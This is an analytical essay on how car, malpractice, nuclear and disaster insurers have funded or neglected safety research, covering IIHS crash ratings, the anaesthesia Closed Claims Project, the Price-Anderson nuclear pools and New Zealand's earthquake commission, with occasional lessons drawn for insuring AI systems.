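About half of the first cars tested earned a marginal or poor rating, but since the 2013 model year nearly all have earned a good one. A test that every car passes no longer gives manufacturers a reason to improve, so IIHS keeps adding harder ones. In one frontal test, a smaller part of the car hits the barrier, and most cars did badly at first. Manufacturers improved the driver's side, but some neglected the passenger's side, which IIHS had not tested. IIHS then began to test that side.

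### Do the ratings predict deaths and claims?

A good rating would mean little if it only showed that engineers had learned to pass the test. In 2011 two IIHS researchers, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund, compared the institute's side-impact ratings with ten years of American crash records. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The figure was 64% for cars rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal. It is reassuring that the risk fell with each better rating. The study also compared people who had already crashed, which makes it less likely that the lower death rates arose because careful drivers chose better cars. More such studies by researchers whom insurers do not employ would still be useful.

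The claims data show savings for insurers too. HLDI found that cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, had 15% to 17% lower collision losses. Manufacturers then fitted it to more cars, and the federal government later required it on all new ones. This is a very high r for one invention, although IIHS and HLDI measured its benefits and did not invent it.

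Supporters of AI insurance sometimes credit car insurers with more than this evidence supports. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 safety standard for AI agents, cites both UL and IIHS in making its case. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, write that IIHS's ratings and its lobbying for air bags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. IIHS probably did contribute, but it did little research of its own before 1969, and by 1994, the year before its first ratings, the death rate per mile had already fallen to less than a third of its late-1960s level. Seat belts, better roads and federal standards also contributed to that fall.

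### The air bag campaign

About half of American drivers in the 1980s did not wear seat belts, even where the law required it. An air bag protects drivers without their having to do anything. IIHS showed in crash tests that air bags worked, and a congressional committee watched highlights from the test film. Carmakers resisted air bags for years, partly because of the cost and the threat of lawsuits if a bag failed to inflate.

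When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring air bags or automatic belts, the insurer State Farm sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not justified its decision. The rule returned, and Congress later required air bags in all new cars.

The insurers argued that air bags would save lives and also save insurers millions of dollars in claims, according to an article from FEE, a free-market foundation. Car buyers would pay for the equipment, and insurers would keep the savings until premiums came down. Fire insurers had the same advantage once manufacturers paid for UL's tests, but air bags offered it on a larger scale because a legal requirement would eventually put them in nearly every insured car. New York passed a law requiring insurers to take at least $50 a year off the premium for a car with air bags, rather than waiting for competition to pass the savings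 on.

The campaign counts against Avraham and Porat's view that insurers as a group benefit when some danger persists, because the industry fought for years for a rule that it expected to reduce claims. Insurers may have cared more about savings over the next few years than about the size of their market decades later.

It is less certain whether those savings arrived. Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) reports an IIHS estimate that air bags cut deaths in frontal crashes by 24% beyond what seat belts achieve. It also cites a 1995 study by the economists Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner, who found higher injury and collision claims for cars with air bags from the 1989 to 1993 model years. Peterson thought that drivers who felt safer drove more aggressively. But early air bags were not spread evenly across models and buyers, so some of the difference may come from who bought the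 cars. Both findings could be true, because fatal crashes are a small share of claims and a garage has to replace an air bag after it inflates. A safety device can therefore prevent deaths without saving insurers much money.

IIHS's *Membership* says that the institute does not lobby, which matters for its tax status, but its published history includes IIHS among the safety advocates "who lobbied for decades" for air bags. Its current strategic plan proposes to supply analysis to advocacy groups, which then make their own appeals to legislators.

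### Why competitors keep paying

The more than 100 insurers that support IIHS and HLDI write 94% of the liability premiums for private cars in the United States. Each contributes to the budget in proportion to its premiums, so a company with 9.4% of the national market pays a tenth of the bill. If it left, it would still benefit from safer cars, and the other members' bills would rise by a ninth.

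Almost every rival pays at the same rate, so the expense doesn't let one insurer undercut another. The rate is also low. Americans spend more than $300 billion a year on car insurance, so even an institute costing $50 million a year would add less than two cents to a $100 premium.

Members also get exclusive access to a database of claims from companies with about 85% of the market, and to software that identifies a car's features from its serial number. An insurer needs this information to price new models, and even a large company would see too few claims on a rare model to judge it alone. ProPublica's *Highway Loss Data Institute* shows that HLDI took in $5.2 million in 2024, 97% of it from services and none from donations. Members that leave lose the data, though they can still read the crash ratings in a newspaper.

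Even so, IIHS works to attract and keep members. New members pay 20% of the full rate in their first year and reach 100% in their fifth. In its strategic plan, the institute makes keeping existing members the main aim of its membership work and proposes to track how much each company uses its services. IBHS, which relies far more on contributions, covers a noticeably smaller share of its market. The difference suggests that competitors pay more readily for research when it comes with data they can use in their own business.

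### What made fire and car accidents easier to study

Cars crash often, so HLDI can detect a 15% difference in losses between two groups of cars within a few years. Crashes mostly involve one or two cars, so no single crash threatens an insurer's survival. Early electrical fires produced much less data, but a laboratory could reproduce their causes. In both cases engineers could build a test that resembled the accident. A car that protects a dummy at 40 miles per hour will usually protect a person in a similar crash, because the same physics applies.

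The products also changed slowly enough for the research to stay useful. A car model stays on sale for several years and on the road for many more, so a finding about its structure affects claims for a long time, and T in the funding condition is high. Even for switches and fire doors, UL needed daily factory inspections to make sure that products stayed the same. Trout worries that past losses may not predict future ones because AI changes so fast. He adds that engineers can stress-test an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear power plant, but a test result for one version will not necessarily hold for the next.

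Very little of the work at these laboratories was basic science. By 1914 inspectors and agents in the field did 60% of UL's work, and most of the rest was testing. IIHS mainly evaluates cars that others designed, and IBHS does the same for buildings. Their most fundamental contributions were often better ways to measure harm. The furnace curve let laboratories compare fire tests, and in the 1970s IIHS developed an injury severity score that doctors could use to judge the danger to a patient with several injuries. The closest equivalent in AI safety is research on evaluation methods, which would let insurers compare the systems they cover.

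## Malpractice insurers and the safety of anaesthesia

American malpractice insurers, which cover doctors and hospitals against lawsuits by patients, had compiled thousands of detailed files on medical accidents in order to settle claims. They had no laboratory like those of the fire and car insurers, but in the 1980s they let anaesthetists study the files on anaesthesia to find out what was killing patients.

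### A specialty that was costly to insure

Lawsuits against American doctors surged from the mid-1970s, and premiums rose with them. Anaesthetists made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients (Cheney 1999, *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*). In many areas they paid two to three times the average premium for all doctors (Hyman and Silver 2005, *The Poor State of Health Care Quality*). Their accidents were often catastrophic, because a patient without oxygen can suffer brain damage within minutes. Patients had also rarely met the anaesthetist before the operation, so they had no relationship that might have discouraged them from suing.

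In April 1982, ABC television broadcast a programme predicting that 6,000 Americans would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia that year. For months afterwards, patients arriving for surgery asked whether anaesthesia was safe.

The Harvard engineer Jeffrey Cooper recalls in *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, a letter to the trade magazine PSQH, that insurers and doctors' organisations usually dealt with malpractice costs by fighting claims and lobbying for limits on payments. Ellison Pierce, the 1984 president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), wanted instead to prevent the injuries that led to claims. One of the programmes he started that year was the Closed Claims Project.

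### What the settled files showed

The idea came from a lawyer, who told a trainee anaesthetist in Seattle that insurers' files probably held a lot of data on anaesthetic accidents. The trainee and his professor, Richard Ward, reviewed ten years of Washington State cases at the insurer Aetna. The national project then approached another large insurer, St. Paul, and about 15 doctor-owned insurers. Ward (1986), in *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data*, called their cooperation outstanding.

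Severe accidents are so rare that even several hospitals together see too few to study, but insurers had already gathered cases from many hospitals. A typical file held the hospital and anaesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert opinions, summaries of sworn testimony and the amount paid.

Practising anaesthetists volunteered to visit the insurers and fill in a standard form for each case. They judged whether the care had been adequate and whether monitors on the market at the time of the review would have prevented the injury, even if no hospital had them when it happened. The project's investigators checked every form. If one questioned a judgement, a second looked at the case, and if they still disagreed, three of them settled it. By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

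The entries left out the names of the patient, doctor, hospital and insurer, and nobody could match an entry to its original file. The cases were also over, so an insurer risked little by sharing them. After a cyberattack, by contrast, lawyers often restrict who may see the findings.

Breathing problems caused a large share of the deaths and brain injuries. Sometimes the anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. Among the first 432 cases, 29 patients died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed the misplaced tube in time. In 18 of the 29, someone had missed the mistake despite listening to both sides of the chest, a common way to check the tube.

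Two new devices could catch such errors. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, uses light to measure the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, and soon shows whether the tube is in the airway. In a group of 156 cases, the reviewers estimated that these monitors would have prevented 20% of the injuries, but those injuries accounted for $13 million of the $24 million that insurers had paid. If this estimate was right, r in the funding condition was about 54%, compared with 5% in the earlier example.

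The reviewers already knew how each case had ended, which may have made the injuries look easier to prevent than they were. Cheney also warned that the risk of an anaesthetic cannot be calculated from the files, because nobody knows how many anaesthetics the insured doctors gave and many injured patients never sue. He regarded the data as a source of hypotheses that other studies would have to test. One hypothesis came from the cases of 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the rest suffered permanent brain damage, although the staff had treated the cardiac arrests properly by the standards of the time. The project suggested giving adrenaline earlier, and later case reports supported this.

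### Harvard's insurer asks the doctors for standards

Harvard's teaching hospitals jointly owned their malpractice insurer, the Controlled Risk Insurance Company (CRICO), which made it a captive insurer. In the mid-1980s its head of loss prevention, James Holzer, told the hospitals' chiefs of anaesthesia how much their specialty was costing and implored them to tackle the causes. CRICO gave a committee of anaesthetists access to its closed claims, and the committee concluded that the most important common problem was failure to monitor the patient.

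The Harvard department adopted its standards in March 1985, according to APSF's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring*. The standards required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout the operation and to check blood pressure regularly. Most anaesthetists already did so, but John Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee, recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that some still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break.

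The committee left pulse oximetry out of the first standards because it expected influential older colleagues to resist, a decision that nearly split its members. However, *Risk Management and Patient Safety* (Manuel, McCarthy and Berry, 2010), a later account by CRICO's managers, lists standards for pulse oximetry among the results of the claims review. Cooper's version is probably more reliable about the first standards because he sat on the committee.

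The ASA adopted similar national rules in October 1986. It encouraged pulse oximetry at first and required it from 1989. Cheney says that when the society wrote its rules on monitors, the claims data were the only substantial national evidence in their favour.

The ASA deliberately called the rules "standards", knowing that a doctor who ignored them and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court. Trout argues that an insurer might prefer a low legal standard, which would lead us to expect resistance from CRICO, but CRICO had asked for action. Many doctors feared that written rules would help patients' lawyers, but Pierce later said this had not happened. The rules may have created few new claims because most anaesthetists already followed them.

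### Who paid

The ASA paid all the costs of the Closed Claims Project, and the reviewers volunteered their time. Insurers provided the files, and those that asked received the project's data to use in their own safety work.

In 1985 Pierce and his colleagues also founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which publishes a newsletter and funds research. The ASA gave it $100,000 to start. According to Cooper (2007), in *The APSF*, two equipment makers matched this, Ohmeda directly and Puritan Bennett through its charitable foundation. Cooper mentions no founding gift from an insurer, although Holzer sat on the original board. At the average 1985 premium of $18,112 given in Medical Economics, six anaesthetists together paid more that year than the ASA's $100,000.

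The equipment makers had a commercial interest because the foundation strongly promoted pulse oximetry and other monitoring. APSF's *Our Founders and Their Gift of Core Principles* says that a shared commitment to safety overcame any conflict of interest. The foundation is judging its own donors, so independent evidence on the monitors is more reliable.

Insurers contributed money later, when there was something for doctors to adopt. According to Stoelting's *APSF History*, the foundation's grants in the late 1980s helped develop realistic patient simulators, on which anaesthetists can practise emergencies. CRICO later charged anaesthetists 35% less if they did simulator training and some shorter activities.

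CRICO also extended claims research to other specialties. After its files showed that poor communication contributed to many surgical errors, it brought Harvard's chiefs of surgery together to list events that a junior doctor should report to the senior surgeon. A study at four hospitals found that senior surgeons did not hear about a third of such events. Other insurers have adopted CRICO's system for classifying claims. The Doctors Company, a large insurer owned by doctors, used it to code every case in *Analysis of Closed Claims in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a study of claims from 2010 to 2024.

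### Lower premiums within a few years

In 1987 the Massachusetts Medical Malpractice Joint Underwriting Association offered anaesthetists a discount if they followed the ASA's standards and used both new monitors where appropriate. Such an association is a pool of insurers, often formed under legal pressure, that covers risks the ordinary market refuses. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) gives the prices for a policy covering injuries that happened during the year, whenever the patient sued. The rating compares an anaesthetist's expected cost with that of the lowest-risk doctors.

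| From July | Risk rating | Premium before discount | After 20% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, not following the standards | 5 | $24,268 | No discount |
| 1988, following them | 4 | $20,210 | $16,168 |
| 1989, following them | 3.5 | $20,088 | $16,070 |
| 1990, following them | 3 | $17,219 | $13,775 |

The discount reduced a rating of 3 to an effective 2.4, so the price relative to what the lowest-risk doctors paid had roughly halved. Insurers in at least six other states, several of them mutuals or owned by doctors, offered discounts for following the standards or using the monitors. At Harvard, CRICO cut the anaesthetists' premium from $17,690 to $11,750 in one year.

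The Massachusetts pool had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received none between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the following eleven months. The drop is encouraging, but it is hard to attribute entirely to the monitors. Patients often sue a year or more after an injury, so some of the claims expected in 1988 would have come from operations before the scheme began.

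Across the country, anaesthesia's share of malpractice costs fell from 11% to 3.6% over fifteen years. By 2005, anaesthetists' average premium was about 37% below its 1985 level, adjusted for inflation.

### Monitors, drugs or training?

Hyman and Silver report that deaths from anaesthesia fell in about a decade from between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 operations to 1 in 200,000. The early figures were rough estimates. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist who reviewed the evidence in 2002, disputed the improvement and found a stable rate of about 1 in 13,000. Part of the gap may arise because the 1 in 200,000 figure usually refers to healthy patients. Anaesthetists also began to accept much frailer patients, so an overall death rate would understate the progress.

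Monitoring was also only one of several changes. New drugs had fewer dangerous side effects, training grew to three years, and redesigned machines stopped staff from accidentally shutting off the oxygen. Some of the improvement began before the standards could have had much effect. *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* (Wood, 1986) shows that anaesthetists insured by St. Paul reported claims 39% more often than the average doctor in 1979 but only 4.7% more often in 1985. St. Paul lowered the anaesthetists' risk rating in July 1985, more than a year before the ASA adopted its standards.

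Eichhorn's own before-and-after study covered about a million patients at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988. It found eight preventable major accidents, only one of them after the standards were introduced. In *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government, Islam and Auerbach point out that the difference was not statistically significant. Roughly a quarter of the study period came after the standards, so one would expect about two of the eight accidents in that period even if the standards had no effect.

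Islam and Auerbach also describe a randomised trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 surgical patients. Staff with the monitor detected more episodes of low oxygen, but the researchers found no difference in deaths or complications. This is evidence against large everyday benefits, but the trial was too small to show much about rare disasters. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only about two patients would have died from anaesthesia.

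The claims files contain better evidence for the monitors. Wood reported in 1986 that claims against anaesthetists had become less frequent but were still unusually severe. Severity fell later. Death and brain damage made up 56% of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s. Among these severe cases, injuries from inadequate breathing became less common, and injuries from tubes in the oesophagus also declined, but by less. Injuries from difficulty inserting the tube, which a monitor does little to prevent, stayed about as common. Better training should have reduced all three. Monitoring therefore probably prevented many of the worst injuries, although nobody has measured how many.

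### Why the policyholders paid

When research cuts claims and competition then lowers premiums, policyholders get the savings that insurers cannot keep. In the earlier example of a $50 million project, those savings were $150 million. Policyholders therefore have a reason to pay for research themselves if they can organise. Anaesthetists already had a national society that collected dues, and individual members soon benefited from discounts.

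High premiums alone were not enough to prompt a safety campaign. Obstetricians and surgeons faced them too, but few other medical societies launched campaigns comparable to the anaesthetists'. Anaesthetists had unusually good conditions for such a campaign, because one kind of failure caused much of the cost and manufacturers were just beginning to sell devices that detected it.

AI developers and deployers could share the files of settled claims in the same way, and the research would cost their insurers little. But an anaesthesia claim closes about five years after the injury. Lessons about keeping patients supplied with oxygen still apply by then, whereas the AI model behind a claim may no longer be in use. Old files would be most useful for studying mistakes that persist from one model to the next, such as giving an AI agent more access than its task requires. Researchers could not use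 them to identify kinds of accident that have never happened.

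## Nuclear power: what the insurance pools paid for and what they left to others

Malpractice insurers had thousands of old claims that researchers could learn from, but insurers had none for nuclear power when American utilities began to consider it in the 1950s. One accident might also have cost more than any single insurer could pay, so insurers eventually covered reactors through industry pools. The pools paid mainly for inspections and left research to the federal government and the utilities, even though, under the funding condition, a pool that covers a whole market should be among the insurers most likely to pay for research.

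### How Congress made reactors insurable

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and sell enough policies that premiums from good years cover losses in bad ones. Neither method worked for nuclear power. If ten reactors each paid $100,000 a year, their insurers would need 60 years to collect $60 million, and an accident could happen in the first. A release of radiation might also bring claims on thousands of ordinary home and business policies in the same district.

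Insurers responded by pooling their money. The first policies from the predecessors of American Nuclear Insurers, today's liability pool, had a limit of $60 million, according to the pool's own history. Insurers kept nuclear accidents out of their other business, and every American property and liability policy still excludes them.

Utilities wanted more protection than that. Trout reports that they largely refused to enter the market without affordable cover, and this helped bring about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, explains that the government agreed to cover another $500 million, and that nobody could sue a reactor's owner for more than the total of $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), describes the act's two aims as making sure there was money for victims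 and removing a barrier that kept private companies out of nuclear power.

### Who would pay after an accident today

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provides $500 million of liability cover for each reactor site. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for it, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. Owners owe an equal share for every large reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If that might not be enough, they can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

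If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, ANI would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, which is $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same $100 million for it as the owner of a faultless one, so it would bear 1% of the damage it caused to others. A company with 20 reactors would pay $2 billion even if none of them was involved.

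If the damage were $30 billion, the money would run out at about $16.3 billion. Congress would then have to decide whether to give victims more, and it has not promised any amount.

### Inspections and the safety rating

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect the sites it insures, recommend changes and help investigate claims. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as a supplement to those by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

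The inspections also affect the price. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes how ANI set premiums in the 1980s. ANI started with the reactor's size and location, since an accident near a city would injure more people. Once a reactor had run for two years, ANI also applied an "engineering rating factor", based on radiation exposure, compliance with regulations, significant incidents and the integrity of the containment building. This factor could cut the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%.

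On the average premium of $800,000, the best rating saved a utility $400,000 a year compared with the worst. That was a modest incentive to spend several million dollars on a safety system, especially since utilities could usually pass their premiums on to customers.

ANI's rating does seem to track safety. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel 2023) relates nuclear premiums to several safety measures, and Trout cites Gudgel's work as showing that the rating correlates with NRC reports and with a usually confidential INPO index. Part of the correlation with NRC reports arises because ANI includes a plant's regulatory record in its rating. These correlations are good evidence that ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but they don't show that the rating made any plant safer.

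### An accident at an insured plant

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core of Unit 2 melted. The insurance pools had $140 million of liability cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They had spent about $71 million on claims and lawsuits by the time the last case ended in 2003.

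The owner, General Public Utilities, lost far more. Dubin and Rothwell report that the clean-up alone was expected to cost $1 billion, and the company had only $300 million of property insurance. It arranged $412 million of credit to buy electricity, and state regulators did not let it earn a return on the plant while it was idle.

The accident clearly counts against the view that insurers keep their clients safe. In the insurers' defense, Unit 2 had been in commercial operation for only three months, so under the two-year rule its own safety record could not yet have affected its premium. But a similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The liability pools covered both plants, so they were in a good position to pass on the warning.

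### The utilities inspect and insure one another

Utilities feared that another accident anywhere would threaten all their plants, and they set up INPO within a year of Three Mile Island. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* gives its initial budget as $11 million a year. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to evaluate each plant. It also accredits training programmes and runs a network that analyses incidents at one plant and alerts the rest, which was missing after Davis-Besse.

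The utilities also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to pay for replacement electricity when an accident shuts a reactor. Its early policies paid nothing for the first 26 weeks and then up to $156 million over two years. NEIL later added property insurance. The NRC now requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

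NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would therefore lose the insurance it needs to satisfy the NRC. The membership requirement solves the free-rider problem that the fire and car insurers' laboratories still face.

Members also have a direct interest in how careful the others are. According to AM Best, a credit-rating agency, NEIL can call on its members for ten times their premium if it needs the money. NEIL employs its own loss-prevention specialists, supported by a panel of nuclear engineers.

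### Who paid for safety research

The liability and property pools paid for engineers who assessed individual plants. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper on how the property pool set its prices, lists the expenses that premiums had to cover: commissions, administration, inspections, taxes, overheads, and an allowance for profit and contingencies, but not research.

The pool could not have afforded much research. Its expenses from 1957 to 1979 totaled $40 million, according to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981). At the rate of its first budget, INPO would have spent that sum in less than four years.

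The federal government paid for the major studies of how likely accidents were. The Atomic Energy Commission, and then the NRC, sponsored the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, an attempt to trace every sequence of failures that could melt a core. The NRC then had Oak Ridge National Laboratory search records from 1969 to 1979 for incidents that could have led to severe damage.

Utilities jointly fund the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which opened a centre to analyse the Three Mile Island accident. In 1986 it held a conference on installing new computer displays that show operators the safety status of their reactor. INPO's work was closer to loss control for a whole industry, although its findings about incidents could help any operator.

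American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) does some useful upstream work that falls short of a research programme. Its engineers sit on committees that write standards for the nuclear industry, and it lists the evaluation of new reactor designs among its services.

A monopoly did not make research worthwhile for the pools, partly because their losses were small. Apart from Three Mile Island, accidents and incidents at reactors had cost the liability pool less than $350,000 by 1981. Its members could also have absorbed the worst case. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the largest possible loss from one accident in 1980 was $460 million, half of which foreign reinsurers would have paid. The rest was about 4% of a year's profits for the members covered by one investment survey. In their annual reports for 1979, members barely mentioned Three Mile Island and often wrote more about hurricanes.

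The liability pool set aside part of each premium for claims and, ten years later, refunded what it had not used. In 1983 it returned 37% of the premiums it had collected in 1973. If research had prevented accidents, the utilities would have received much of the benefit as larger refunds, so *k* in the funding condition was low even though the pool had no competitors. The utilities had the most to gain, both from the refunds and from keeping their plants running. They already owned NEIL and paid for INPO and EPRI, so it made little difference to them which of the three did the research.

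### Did insurers judge the risk better than the government?

Trout, who proposes both ANI and NEIL as models for insuring AI, argues that nuclear insurers priced the danger remarkably well as early as the 1970s. Trout writes that they put serious incidents at roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government study put them at 1 in 20,000. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

Chernick and colleagues, consultants to the NRC, inferred the figure of 1 in 400 from premiums, since no insurer had published one. A typical reactor in the property pool paid about $1.4 million a year for $300 million of cover. They assumed that 30% of the premium went to expenses, which leaves $980,000 for claims, and that total losses would account for 75% of claims, or $735,000. Dividing $735,000 by $300 million implies a yearly chance of a total loss of about 1 in 410. They did similar calculations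 for other policies, adjusted for refunds and investment income, and settled on about 1 in 400 for the two commercial pools, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

Insurers set these 1981 premiums after Three Mile Island. By then American reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years and had one accident that closed a plant for good, so an insurer could have come close to 1 in 400 by counting accidents. The two figures also describe different events. The consultants estimated the chance of accidents roughly comparable to one that permanently closes a reactor and leaves extra contamination, while the government estimated the chance of a core melting. The consultants warned that the two figures were "not strictly comparable".

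Wood offers a fairer test, using prices from before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, testified at a licensing hearing for the plant. Insurers charged $1,000 per million dollars of cover at the top of the policy, and he estimated that 58% of this was for claims. That implied a chance of about 1 in 1,700 of an accident causing at least $40 million of offsite damage. Wood applied the same method to an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, where the initial settlement was $25 million.

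| Basis of the estimate | Accident it describes | One in how many reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | $25 million of damage off the site | 1,060 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | $25 million of damage off the site | 33,000 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | Melted core | 20,000 |
| Premiums in 1981 | Reactor closed for good, with extra contamination | 400 |
| Incidents from 1969 to 1979 | Severe core damage | 220 to 590 |

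Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years. The government's estimate implied only a 1.5% chance of such an accident by then, while the 1973 premiums implied about 38%. So the insurers' prices were much closer to the true risk, although a single accident can't show how close.

The pools' success may owe more to caution than to knowledge. Insurers commonly charge extra for risks they cannot spread, so the probability implied by their prices is too high. The pools' general manager said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, so the price underlying Denenberg's figure of 1 in 1,700 reflected the minimum return insurers would accept rather than a forecast of accidents.

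Trout also cites an NRC staff report, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), as showing that the insurers had been more accurate. Taylor does not examine premiums and warns that the report's estimates of absolute risk are very uncertain. The Oak Ridge study supports Trout better. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (NRC, 1982), the range in the last row of the table. A team that INPO assembled with EPRI and the utilities concluded that this estimate was thirty times too high, partly because plants had since fixed some of the faults (NRC, 1983).

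American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core meltdown. At a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, there should have been about ten. That rate may have been about right for the reactors of the 1970s, but it is far too high for later ones.

### How much of the improvement came from insurance?

Taylor's report found that the most dangerous kinds of incident, which had dominated the risk in the 1970s, did not recur in the 1980s. It attributes this mostly to the rules that the NRC imposed after Three Mile Island. For example, the NRC required better backup systems for supplying water to the steam generators, and these backup systems became 5 to 100 times more reliable. It also required clearer control rooms and emergency procedures that operators could follow before they knew what had gone wrong.

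The report also credits INPO. The industry set targets for reducing unplanned shutdowns, and INPO tracked the shutdowns and studied their causes. By 1990 the average reactor had about 1.6 automatic shutdowns a year, close to the target of 1.5. But the NRC's staff were judging their own agency's work, and they concede that the separate contributions of the NRC, INPO and individual utilities "cannot be measured".

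Taylor's report does not list insurers among the causes of the improvement. Trout credits them with a substantial part of it and counts operator accreditation among their efforts, but INPO runs the training accreditation and the utilities pay for it. NEIL's contribution is easier to defend, because its membership rule and premiums attach financial consequences to INPO's judgements. But utilities had another strong reason to listen to INPO. Dubin and Rothwell put the cost of replacing a typical reactor's electricity at $510 million a year, hundreds of times the reactor's liability premium.

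### Does the liability cap make owners less careful?

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, since without it plant owners would have to pay more or buy more insurance. The economist Anthony Heyes argues that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for off-site damage, and that investors make good decisions only when they face the full consequences. AIER, a free-market research institute, argues in *Nuclear Power* (2026) that market conditions rather than government should determine both insurance and safety.

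Wood agreed in 1981 that the cap was too low, but he pointed out that abolishing it would not make owners pay for everything, because a company can pay only what it is worth. Owners also lose their plant in a serious accident, whatever their legal liability. The cap has risen from $560 million in 1957, or roughly $6.5 billion in today's money, to more than $16 billion now. All of that increase has come from the reactor owners. ANI's limit of $500 million is worth over a quarter less than the $60 million that insurers offered in 1957, which would be about $700 million today.

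Reitze and Rowe (1987) objected that the owners' contributions give only an illusion of cover, because nobody sets the money aside in advance. Owners still don't set aside the $15 billion. A serious accident might lead regulators to close similar reactors, and their owners would owe the money just as they lost their income. Owners can pay in annual instalments, which makes default less likely, but victims may have to wait for compensation.

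The equal shares are harder to justify than the cap. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how quickly a utility would install a new safety system costing up to $17 million. With contributions of $5 million per reactor, the limit at the time, it would wait 3.8 years. Raising the contribution to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.6 years, but the wait fell to 1.7 years if installing the system also cut the utility's contribution by 30%. The exact numbers depend on many assumptions, including that customers would not pay the contribution. Still, Congress has since raised the maximum contribution about thirtyfold and kept the shares equal.

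The cap also affects which research the industry has reason to fund. Owners gain from any work that prevents a meltdown, because they keep their plants. But as with any policy limit, the industry doesn't pay for damage above the cap. If a better containment building cut the damage from the worst accident from $30 billion to $20 billion, the whole saving would go to victims and taxpayers. The government is the natural funder for research of that kind.

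## Disaster pools: earthquakes, terrorism and oil spills

New Zealand's experience with earthquakes suggests that insurers can have reason to study disasters that seldom happen. The country's public disaster insurer has paid for research for more than twenty years, even though its losses are extremely correlated because one earthquake can damage most of the houses in a city. The American nuclear pools, whose losses were also rare, left research to others despite having no competitors.

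### One levy rate for every insured home

After a run of earthquakes in the 1930s and 1940s, private earthquake insurance in New Zealand became expensive and hard to find. The government set up a public scheme in 1945. The Natural Hazards Commission, long known as the Earthquake Commission (EQC), runs it. The Commission's *Annual Report 2024/25* (Natural Hazards Commission Toka Tū Ake, 2025) explains that anyone who insures a home against fire automatically gets cover for earthquakes, landslides, volcanic eruptions, hydrothermal activity and tsunamis. The Commission pays up to the first NZ$300,000 of damage to a house, plus sales tax, and the private insurer pays the rest.

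Every homeowner pays the same rate, whether the house is beside an active fault or in a quiet region. Since October 2022 the rate has been 16 cents per NZ$100 of cover, or NZ$480 a year before tax for a house with the full NZ$300,000 of cover. New Zealand's finance ministry, the Treasury, has defended public cover partly on the grounds that it stops the cost of disasters from falling too heavily on particular regions. But the levy gives nobody a reason to build somewhere safer.

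The Commission tries to make up for this by publishing a map of past claims for home buyers to check and by commenting on councils' plans for new housing. In 2024–25 it made 17 formal submissions on government policies and local plans, and officials fully or partly accepted 49% of its recommendations.

### A legal function and a test for grants

The Natural Hazards Insurance Act 2023 lists helping with and funding natural hazards research among the Commission's functions. The research must have the potential to benefit insured homeowners or reduce the future cost of the cover. The cost criterion resembles the funding condition, but the benefit criterion is broader because it allows research that helps homeowners without saving the Commission money.

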